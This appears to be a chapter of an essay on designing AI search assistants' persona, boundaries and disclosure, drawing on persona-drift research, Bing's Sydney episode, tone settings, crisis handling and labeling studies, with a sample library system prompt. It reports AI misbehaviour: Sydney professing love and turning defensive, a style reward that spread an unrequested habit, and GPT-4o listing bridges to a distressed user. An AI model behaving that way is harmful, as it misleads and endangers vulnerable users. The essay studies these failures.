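Bing's model may have had too little of that training. In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The Journal's sources were anonymous, but the warning described the problem well.

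This explanation and the role-play account support each other, because a model with less training as an assistant is closer to a base model, so the conversation can more easily push it into another role. However, haste with GPT-4 might not fully explain the problem. Mollman reports that Microsoft told the Verge that the Sydney it began testing in India ran on earlier models. If one of those models wrote the replies Gupta posted, the problem existed before GPT-4 arrived in Bing.

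### Measuring a persona inside the model

Researchers can now look for a persona in a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some character traits correspond roughly to directions.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in the activations of two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, that correspond to traits including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Measuring a model's position along a direction can reveal that further training has changed its character, and pushing its activations along the direction can strengthen or weaken the trait.

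Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters in three larger models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, asked every role the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the ordinary assistant, with reviewers and consultants among the most similar and bards and ghosts among the least. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the model's default character.

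Researchers had AI models talk with users simulated by other AI models, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each tested model had 100 conversations on each of four subjects with each simulated user. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

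The messages that moved a model away from its default persona included demands that it reflect on its own processes, questions about what its experience was like, and emotional confessions. The model kept its default persona when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or practical instructions. Roose's questions about feelings, stress and a shadow self were like the messages that caused the shift. His question about a rake was more like the practical requests, and it got a sensible answer.

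The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on that message than on its previous position. This favors search tools, because most searches are limited, practical requests that keep a model in character. But what a user writes depends on the conversation so far, so earlier turns still have an indirect effect.

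Leaving the default assistant character isn't always harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but playing the demon produced more harmful replies. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harm (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in place with a method called *activation capping*. It changes the activations *h* at a layer as follows, where *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed:

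h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along the axis. If it is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 10, the position is 7 and *v* has a length of 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of *v* and brings the position up to 10. Setting τ near the assistant's typical position gave the best results.

When prompts deliberately assigned Qwen and Llama a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. With that reduction, a model that had complied with 80 out of 100 such prompts would still comply with about 32. Capping did not lower the models' overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

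The evidence that capping helps with drift in ordinary conversation consists of a few replayed transcripts. In one, an increasingly isolated user confided in Qwen, which promised, "I will be with you forever." In the replay with capping, Qwen remained supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

None of the three models was among the most capable available, and the simulated users may not have behaved like real ones. The drifting models also had no system prompt, so the experiment measured how far a default character moves without an operator's instructions. A search company's instructions might reduce this drift. A company that uses another firm's model without access to its activations also cannot use capping.

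### Drift in 2026

Newer models still drift, though by very different amounts. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations on a record of a real programming session with 1,242 user turns. They copied the session at 12 points, asked each copy unrelated questions, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect later turns. When asked about its favorite programming language in a fresh conversation, a model might answer that it had no preferences, but after hours of programming it might choose Python and praise its speed.

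An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model meaningless filler as long as the real session. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after the filler, so length alone could not explain the change.

In a larger analysis of 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward. Replacing older parts of a session with a summary, as programming tools do when the text gets too long, made almost no difference. A 78-token reminder that the model was an AI without preferences, along with a formatting example, brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. Repeating the original instructions worked about as well, so the wording may not matter much.

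Other research finds that conversation length does matter. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites studies in which models followed instructions less reliably as conversations grew longer, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. The findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. A model can become more casual early in a session but take much longer to stop following a rule, such as one about giving sources.

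One study cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that models gradually stopped following users' instructions and returned to their default responses. If the same happens with operators' instructions, a library assistant that is supposed to be brief and reserved is more likely to slowly return to the chatty manner of a general assistant than to become another Sydney.

The size of the drift in *ContextEcho* depends heavily on the judge. In the larger analysis, five AI judges disagreed on whether the average change was positive or negative, though they agreed more on which models drifted more. A preference for Python is a much smaller lapse than a declaration of love, but in some tests the older models also ignored a required format or wrote far longer answers than the task required.

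In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added several newer models. Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted the most, by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell between them. Since two models from one company can differ this much, an operator that replaces the model behind its search assistant needs to test for drift again, even if it keeps the same supplier and system prompt.

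## Setting the persona and its boundaries

An operator can't fully control how a long conversation affects a model, but it can limit the conversation's length. A length limit is one kind of boundary, which is a rule about what a tool will discuss, for how long, and in what relation to the user. Every boundary also hinders some people with harmless purposes, so an operator has to weigh that against what the boundary prevents.

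### Limits on length

On February 17, 2023, three days after Roose's conversation, Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot to five turns per session and 50 a day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier exchange from the model's input. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explains that very long sessions could confuse the model.

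A cap keeps the conversation from growing much longer than the system prompt. In the earlier example, the prompt still made up 40% of the text after five exchanges. The cap would have ended Roose's conversation well before he raised the shadow self. It would have helped O'Brien less, since the chatbot turned defensive after a handful of questions, and it would not have helped the person who got "the feeling is mutual" from a single search.

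Most users would hardly have noticed the cap. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, Prakash (2023) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. But the other 10% may have included people with the hardest questions, such as how to choose between two pensions. A good reference interview also takes several turns before the answer comes. Prakash quotes Microsoft as saying that some people used the chatbot for "social entertainment," which the company hadn't fully foreseen, and these users probably lost the most.

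After complaints, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day, and planned to allow 100 a day soon. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes a promise that ordinary searches would stop counting toward the daily total. Until then, a lot of searching could use up a person's chat allowance for the day. Microsoft later raised the session limit from 20 turns to 30 and the daily limit to 300. After 30 turns, the prompt in the example would be only 10% of the text, so the company must have relied less on the cap and more on the model. Its posts report how long people talked but not how often Bing misbehaved, so it is hard to tell how much the cap achieved.

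Microsoft also put a turn counter and a stoplight at the bottom of each reply. These only kept the cutoff from surprising people, but they took almost no effort to add and let people ask their most important question before the conversation ended.

Unlike a session limit, a daily limit restricts how much anyone can come to depend on the tool. The 13-year-old in the lawsuit over Google's AI Mode was exchanging thousands of messages a month, according to her parents' lawyers. A limit of 50 turns a day, or about 1,500 a month, might have cut her use considerably, but she might never have reached a limit of 300 a day, or 9,000 a month. Either limit would apply equally to a girl in trouble and one studying for finals.

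### Tone settings

Soon after the cap, Microsoft gave Bing users a choice of three tones. "Precise" produced shorter answers that stayed closer to search, "Creative" produced longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell in between. The labels were a little unfortunate because they could make someone who wants a fuller answer wonder whether it will be less precise.

In the same update, Microsoft wrote that it had improved some chat behaviors that had "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial." The company didn't name the behaviors, but Bing's new refusals to answer questions about its feelings are more likely candidates than the turn cap, which ended conversations without changing their wording. If so, restrictions meant to stop hostile replies had produced refusals that seemed hostile. An operator that bars a subject therefore also has to choose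 a tone for the refusal. "I can't help with that, but I can look something up for you" sounds more businesslike than "I would prefer not to continue," which sounds offended.

OpenAI now lists many more styles for ChatGPT, with a default and six others. It illustrates them with answers to the same questions, including a typical reference query, "Do ants farm fungi?"

| Style | OpenAI's description | How the sample answer begins |
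|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | "Yep—some ants are basically tiny mushroom farmers." |
| Professional | Polished and precise | "Yes, some ants literally farm fungi." |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty | "Yeah." |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | "Yes—and it's one of the coolest things ants do." |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | "Yes, and they've been doing it far longer than humans" |
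| Efficient | Concise and plain | "Yes. Several ant species, mainly in the tribe Attini" |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry | "Yes, and they're weirdly good at it." |

The default style is neutral for a chat app but too casual for an encyclopedia, since it can begin an answer with "Yep." The efficient style is closest to a reference book, but it suits factual questions, such as those about ants, better than personal ones. When a user worries that a friend read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied, the efficient sample begins, "You are assuming intent from silence."

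OpenAI says a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. Its samples suggest that the facts can change too. In the quirky answer, ants were farming "while dinosaurs were still wandering around," but Ted Schultz and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2024 that ants began farming about 66 million years ago, in the aftermath of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The candid answer describes the workers that tend the fungus but doesn't mention that the ants eat it, though OpenAI may have shortened its samples. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale when they asked models to be warm, which is a reason to check each style for accuracy separately.

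Users can also set ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to "More," "Default" or "Less." OpenAI added these controls in December 2025, probably because of complaints that GPT-5 was cold, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, Komando (2026) recommends the candid style with all four set to "Less" for work, arguing that an opening compliment makes people read the rest too kindly. She adds that removing emoji does not correct a wrong answer. She also thinks most people have never opened the menu. This is her impression rather than a survey result, but it matches general experience with settings, and it means the default matters more than all the other styles combined.

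Tone settings spare people a manner that irritates them, but OpenAI found that they also have an unexpected drawback. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the increase to a style called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word nearly 80 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

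OpenAI had trained the style by rewarding playful answers, and the reward turned out to favor metaphors with creatures in them. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own outputs then went back into its training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never offered the style, still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

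A library that builds its search assistant on a model that brings up goblins unprompted may inherit such mannerisms from a personality the library never offered. A mention of goblins in a chat about photosynthesis is harmless, but the same process could spread worse habits, such as a tendency to flatter.

### Siri AI and the refusal of a relationship

Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it in September. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, dismissed the idea of using it as an AI girlfriend or boyfriend and accused competing chatbots of using sycophancy to draw people in, according to Bonggolto (2026), *Apple's upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend*. He told reporters that Apple sees Siri as a "conversational tool", not a separate chatbot, as quoted in Spoonauer (2026), *Craig Federighi on Siri AI*.

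John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in September, gave the fullest reason in a French television interview. He argued that people learn, grow and find joy through human relationships, which Apple doesn't want to replace. *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'* (Blake, 2026) quotes him as saying that Siri will "kind of resist any attempts to create a relationship."

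A fixed identity seems to be part of the method. Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, posted what he said was one of the first lines of Siri's system prompt: "You are software; you do not experience emotions or have a physical body," followed by "gender, nationality, or personal history." Saleem (2026), in *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software*, reads the line as a guard against controversies over bias. The line would also rule out the travel buddy who loved Canberra, the chatbot that rents an apartment, and Sydney's secret.

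There is some evidence that such lines work, since a similar reminder corrected most of the drift in *ContextEcho*. The main drawback is that a model following the line will probably deny having emotions, though no one knows whether that is true. The instruction "Do not claim to have emotions" would prevent the same declarations of love without asserting whether the model has emotions.

Siri can also end a conversation. Bonggolto describes a beta tester who tried to get it to discuss an explicit image on the screen. Siri replied, "I am ending this conversation," and locked the thread. Many models give way when users keep pushing, and ending the conversation makes that less likely. But the system will sometimes misjudge a request and lock out someone like a nurse with a question about anatomy. The wording also sounds like a person leaving, which is odd for a product that presents itself as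 software. A message such as "This chat is closed because it involved an explicit image. You can start a new one" would enforce the same boundary and make clear what had happened.

Anthropic gave Claude a similar ability in August 2025 for nearly the opposite reason. Its main purpose was to protect the model's welfare, though the company remained "highly uncertain" whether models are conscious, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is 'Dangerous'*. Anthropic also told Claude not to end a conversation with someone who might be about to harm themselves or others, an exception that any tool able to end conversations needs.

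Apple's approach suits a search tool. It also fits the company's business, since Apple earns most of its money from devices and services and gains little from long chats. How well the approach works is uncertain. The account of the locked thread comes from one beta tester, and executives' intentions for a product aren't evidence of its effect on lonely people.

### Copilot as a companion

Microsoft spent 2023 restraining Bing's chatbot, which had professed love, but by October 2025 it was advertising the chatbot's successor, Copilot, as an "AI companion." Mustafa Suleyman, head of the company's consumer AI division, used the term when introducing new Copilot features. Microsoft promised "warmth, personality and even an appearance." The appearance was Mico, an animated character that listens, reacts and changes color during voice conversations. Microsoft also said Copilot would remember what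 mattered to users and look out for their interests.

Suleyman also set limits for Copilot. He wrote that it is "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic," and "will push back on you sometimes, but always respectfully." He said Microsoft was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time" and wanted an AI "that gets you back to your life."

Apple and Microsoft agree about flattery, screen time, and the value of other people. They disagree about whether a friendly assistant makes people more or less likely to turn to each other. Suppose a user writes, "you're the only one who listens to me." In Apple's view, the assistant should decline the role of confidant at once, because it would be a poor substitute for a friend. In Microsoft's view, it should respond with some warmth, since people take advice from someone who seems to care, and then suggest calling a friend. Microsoft's approach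 depends on the user taking that suggestion, because otherwise the warmth only gives them an artificial companion.

Neither company has offered much evidence. Microsoft said it was developing ways to measure an AI's social intelligence, such as whether it improves group chats. Microsoft also needs to test whether Copilot pushes back, because warmth made the models in the Oxford experiment more sycophantic.

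Suleyman himself worries about the effects of warmth. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, an essay from two months earlier, he fears that many people, not only those already at risk of mental illness, will come to believe in the illusion of conscious AI. Microsoft leaves some of the more personal features up to the user. Mico is optional, and "real talk," a style that adapts to the user's mood and challenges their assumptions, is available only to signed-in adults.

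Those conditions are sensible for a companion, but they don't establish how Copilot should sound when it answers a search. The same release describes Copilot Search, which puts written answers beside ordinary results. People who use it to find a plumber haven't opted into a companion. An operator with both products could leave the companion's memory and manner out of search unless the user asks for them.

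Standards bodies have taken up these disagreements. The IEEE, an association of engineers, has a standard on empathic AI with 29 recommended practices. According to Emotional AI Lab, their subjects include emotional dependency, intimate interaction, flattery and crises.

### A person in distress at the search box

Someone who types "i don't want to be here anymore" into a search box could be quoting a song, complaining about a job or talking about suicide, and the operator usually can't tell which. Treating "you mean a lot to me" as a lookup was the safer guess, but here it is safer to assume the person may be at risk. An unneeded crisis number delays a music fan by a second or two, but a suicidal person who gets song lyrics may not try again.

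A *bare answer* would list songs with that line in them. It respects the user's privacy and avoids presuming anything, but it can go badly wrong because a model may answer the literal question and ignore the person. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes a published test in which GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost a job. The job loss and the question about bridges were alarming only in combination.

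A *referral* might read: "If you're thinking about suicide, you can talk to someone now. In the US, call or text 988, free, at any hour. If you're in immediate danger, call 911. If you meant something else, your results are below." A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about them, which is evidence against the worry that naming suicide will plant the idea. The main drawback of a referral is that it can feel like a brush-off, especially when it is repeated word for word, and it also helps only if the person uses the number.

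An *attempt at counseling* would ask what had happened, reflect the person's feelings back and keep the conversation going. This may be what the person wants at two in the morning, when friends are asleep and the crisis line has a queue. But a search tool is badly placed to provide it, because it can't call back the next day or send someone to the person's home. Emotional conversations also made models drift in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and made warm models less accurate in the Oxford experiment, so the people who most need steady, accurate responses may not get them.

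Referral is therefore the best of the three for a search tool, provided the tool keeps responding afterwards. If the person writes back, it should answer kindly and briefly, repeat the offer of help in different words, and ask whether there is someone they could be with tonight. It shouldn't close the chat when they reach a turn limit.

For years, Google has shown a crisis line above the links for many explicit searches about suicide. Its AI-written answers are less dependable. *A Google gond nélkül megírja a gyerek leckéjét* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a test of Google's AI search using 2,624 questions from accounts set to ages 11 and 15. When intervention was called for, AI Overviews gave a suitable helpline or pointed to professional help only 58% of the time. The same system completed all 180 school assignments in the test, ready to hand in.

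*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. This is mildly encouraging, because recognizing distress should be the hard part. An operator can instruct the model to give a referral whenever it recognizes a crisis, and can test whether it does.

Chatbots built for health and mental health haven't solved the problem either. Moen, writing on an app maker's website, collects published tests of how they respond to crises. None of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis, and a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Such tests use invented cases, so they show what a system writes but not what happens to the person who reads it.

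Companies are also starting to involve parents. In September 2025, OpenAI added alerts for signs of acute distress to ChatGPT's parental controls. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google appears to be building similar alerts for Gemini, which until now has filtered its replies to children but had no way to report a conversation. An alert could reach a parent in time to help. It could also lead children to stop asking, and some children are in distress because of a parent. Librarians have long kept readers' questions confidential partly for such reasons, though few would stay silent if a child were in immediate danger.

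The AI Mode lawsuit shows how a boundary can fail when it covers only named products. Loupia (2026) reports in *Google poursuivi après qu'une collégienne a préparé son suicide avec Gemini* that the girl's school had blocked ChatGPT and Gemini, but she could still reach Google's AI through a tab in the search engine. Bloomberg reports that, according to the complaint, many of her messages detailed anxiety, depression and methods of suicide. These remain allegations. Still, a school that permits a search engine now permits a chatbot too, unless the search company gives it a way to separate them. Horváth adds that even parental controls can't completely turn off the summaries above Google's results.

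### A sample instruction for a public library

OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, recommends defining an assistant's personality in the system prompt, where it can guide length, structure and style in every conversation. The eight-line instruction below is for an imaginary American library's chatbot. It is short enough for the library's software to repeat every few turns, which worked well against drift in *ContextEcho*. The software should also enforce any limit on conversation length, since a model may miscount the turns. A limit of twenty turns, with a visible counter, would be a reasonable start.

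> You are the search assistant of Millbrook Public Library. You are an AI system with no personal name or life story.

If the assistant has a name such as Marco, users may ask about Marco, and the model would have to invent the answers. The line leaves out whether the system has feelings, because the library doesn't need to take a position on that.

> Help people find information, books and library services. Give the answer first, in plain, polite sentences, then the source.

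This sets the consultative register of a reference desk. The source lets readers check the answer. Asking the assistant for one every time also gives it the visibly careful manner that people trusted for health claims in the Glasgow experiment.

> Treat a short phrase as something to look up. If a request is unclear, ask one question before answering.

The first sentence should keep the assistant from saying "the feeling is mutual." The second allows a brief reference interview, limited to one question so that someone who only wants the opening hours isn't delayed by more.

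> State well-supported facts plainly and say when you are unsure. On disputes about values, describe the main views fairly and do not choose one.

A model told only to "be neutral" might treat the shape of the earth as a matter of opinion. Instructions that separate facts from values make clear that it should give due weight to the evidence on factual questions and avoid taking sides on questions of value.

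> Correct mistakes politely. Change an answer when the user gives you a good reason, not because they repeat themselves.

This line targets sycophancy, but it still lets the assistant back down when the user is right, as the *Avatar* fan was about the year.

> If someone mentions a loss or a worry, acknowledge it in a few words, then help. Never express love, need, hurt or anger toward a user.

When a user mentions that their dog has died, the assistant offers a four-word condolence. The ban on expressing feelings applies to those directed at the user, so the assistant can still write a valentine or an angry speech for a play.

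> If someone may be thinking of suicide or self-harm, respond kindly and give the 988 and 911 numbers first. Do not give information about methods, act as a counselor, or end the chat.

"May be" sets a low threshold, so the library should accept that the assistant will sometimes offer a crisis line to a person looking for a song. The phone numbers come first because a worried person may not read to the end. The library's software must also exempt these chats from its turn limit.

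> If you cannot help, or a person would do it better, say so and give the reference desk's phone number and hours.

A librarian can read a confusing letter from a landlord with the person who received it and notice that they are upset. If the assistant has the desk's hours, it can avoid sending someone there when no one is staffing it.

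## Telling users what they are talking to

The Millbrook instruction begins by telling the model that it is an AI system. The library's readers never see that line, so the library also has to decide what to tell them. Suppose a reader asks whether the pharmacy on Elm Street is open on Sunday, and the assistant answers that it opens at ten. The library could disclose four things:

- *identity*, the fact that an AI system wrote the answer
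- *provenance*, the company and model behind it
- *ability*, what the system can and cannot do or feel (it can't phone the pharmacy to check, for example)
- *grounds*, the sources of the answer and how certain it is (here, perhaps, the pharmacy's website, last updated in March)

In a reference tool, the most important thing to tell users is usually what an answer is based on. A reader deciding whether to go to Elm Street has reason to call first if they know the opening hours date from March, whereas being told that an AI wrote the answer doesn't help them decide.

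The next thing to tell users is what the system can do, especially in government services. Someone who types "I've moved to 14 Oak Road" into a benefits agency's chatbot may believe they have reported a change of address. The message "This chat can't change your details" will correct them, but an "AI" label won't, because some AI systems can update records. Telling users whether the system has feelings is less urgent, since few people wonder about that when looking up a pharmacy.

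Knowing who built and runs a tool helps readers judge whether those organizations have a stake in the answer. Most people have little use for the model's name, but auditors and journalists need it, so an operator can put it one click away. Telling users whether they are talking to an AI matters most where a human could be replying, such as in a library chat window that staff and a chatbot share.

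### What a face or a typing delay implies

Users also infer what they are talking to from cues such as names, photos and animations. A chat window headed "Emma," with a photo of a smiling woman in a headset, suggests a human employee, and small gray text reading "virtual assistant" may not undo that impression. Three bouncing dots also suggest that a person is typing.

Operators have a reason to make a chatbot seem human. In *Faster Is Not Always Better* (2018), Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues compared a customer-service chatbot that replied instantly with one that paused for a time suited to the message. People found the slower one more human-like and were more satisfied with it. A search tool that really needs four seconds can replace the typing dots with "Searching the catalog", which is true and explains the wait.

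A system can say "I" without implying that it has human experiences. "I checked three reviews" fairly describes a system that has just retrieved three reviews, but "I love that restaurant" falsely implies that the system has eaten there. The reported prompt for Siri AI rules out that second kind of claim, though Siri still has a name and a voice.

### The dispute over "I"

Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist known for his work on interface design, thinks machines should not call themselves "I." According to FlowingData, which quotes a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, he noticed the habit in 2023, when ChatGPT apologized and wrote that it wouldn't be able to help with a request. He wanted it to "clarify responsibility" by explaining that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. ChatGPT's wording sounds like personal regret, while Shneiderman's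 names the company that made the decision, so users who disagree know where to complain.

*The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, an essay in The Common Reader, calls "I" the letter that "turns a search for information into a relationship." It blames the pronoun for suicides and obsessive love, which is far more than the evidence supports. A companion app that wrote "this system will always be here for you" would not be safe just because it avoided "I."

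One reply to Shneiderman is that the alternatives sound silly. KMWorld's *What are your chatbot's pronouns?* gives an example of a chatbot calling itself "it": "It's sorry. It apologizes for its error." Another is that "I" describes the interface well enough. One participant in the exchange *On AI Anthropomorphism* suggests that the underlying model is probably a "we," because it contains material taken from hundreds of thousands of people, while the interface may be an "I," because people seem to find that style workable.

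Most answers from a reference tool need no pronoun for the speaker, so the choice is easier than both sides suggest. "Three branches are open on Sunday" is complete without "I found that." An apology can be "That was wrong. The library closes at six." Shneiderman's advice is most useful for refusals, and a tool can follow it in ordinary English by saying, "The library doesn't allow this assistant to give legal advice."

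A system's use of "I" has a modest measured effect. Michelle Cohn and colleagues, in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that referred to itself as either "I" or "the system." People who saw "I" rated the information as more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice had more effect. People who both read and heard the answers found the system more human-like and its information more accurate overall. A company that makes a spoken search tool should probably give the choice of voice priority over the choice of pronoun.

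### Taking the human touches out

*HumT DumT* (2025) examined collections of paired replies in which people had marked the one they preferred. The preferred replies were about 4% less human-like in tone on average, and also less warm and more socially distant, although many companies assume that users want a human-like manner. The paper scored human-like tone with much the same method that Ibrahim and colleagues later used for warmth.

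Four percent is a small difference, and people choose between replies for many reasons, including accuracy. But the preference held within every topic, including life advice. It seemed especially strong in a dataset with many value-laden questions, where people may have disliked a model that asserted an opinion. Greetings were an exception, as people preferred slightly more human-like replies, for example "Hi! How can I help you?" rather than "State your query."

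*Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) asked people to edit replies to make them less human-like. Participants cut expressions of empathy, interest in the user's views, references to belonging to a group, and customer-service language. Many of these cuts would also make a reference answer shorter and more accurate. A model that writes "we all struggle with this," for example, wrongly includes itself among people.

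The same participants disagreed about whether they wanted human-like text. Some found it friendlier and easier to relate to, and one wrote that it made them "very confident about the response." Another thought it could "blur the lines of reality." The added confidence is a concern because the human touches didn't show whether the response was right.

In a related experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave participants descriptions of language models and recommendation systems, with or without human-like terms, and found no meaningful change in their views. For recommendation systems, ten of the measured outcomes favored the conclusion that the wording made no difference. For language models, nearly all the results were inconclusive, so they do not show that the wording had no effect. The participants only read about the systems, so the experiment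 also does not show what happens when a chatbot describes itself as lonely.

### Labels and reminders

People who know that an AI wrote something don't necessarily discount it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the argument, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

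In other settings a label does reduce trust, even in accurate content. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) describes experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false. In a reference tool, that kind of doubt could lead someone to ignore a correct answer about a drug interaction.

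Labels can also reduce the operator's sales or the user's comfort. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, until they learned the source. Neither result is a good reason for secrecy. Customers who hang up when they learn they are talking to a machine are making a choice that disclosure is meant to allow. But the lost sales give companies a reason not to disclose, so a legislature might not want to leave the decision to them.

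A more specific warning may work better. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. That warning gave people a reason to doubt a particular kind of answer, whereas "AI-generated" applies equally to good and bad answers.

There is less evidence for repeated reminders. They are usually meant to limit attachment, but people who grow attached to a companion generally know it is software. When the 14-year-old Florida boy whose mother sued Character.AI used the app, it displayed a constant notice that everything its characters said was made up. One case can't show that such notices never help. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study companion apps, argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026) that reminders could deepen isolated people's distress by pointing out that their only listener isn't a person.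 Nobody has yet tested this risk well enough to settle the question.

### Sources and doubts

Showing sources can help people, but it can also impress them without helping. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), a team led from the University of Notre Dame found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who checked the citations.

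Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In their experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but adding sources reduced their reliance on the wrong ones. The two studies are compatible if sources mainly protect people who look at them and find something relevant.

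Users who check a citation often would not find support for the claim. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, checked four early products, including Bing Chat. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Those products are old, but the EBU's audit suggests that poor sourcing was still common in 2025. An operator can make checking quicker by putting each link beside the claim it supports, with the date of the page and the relevant line. This helps users much more than a row of logos at the bottom, which looks just as authoritative.

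Expressions of doubt are among the disclosures with the best evidence behind them. Kim and colleagues (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

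This result complicates the case against assistants using "I." "It's not clear" may suggest that doctors are also unsure, while "I'm not sure" attributes the doubt only to the tool. "This assistant couldn't confirm that" might have the same effect without the pronoun, but the experiment didn't test it.

The doubt a tool expresses also has to match its real chance of being wrong. If a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to doubt. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' default answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. A short answer that says "probably"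 when the model is unsure may therefore inform people better than a long, fluent one.

### The law in December 2026

Legislators have concentrated on requiring disclosure that a system is an AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which includes a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not postpone this duty. Generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet a separate duty to mark their output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

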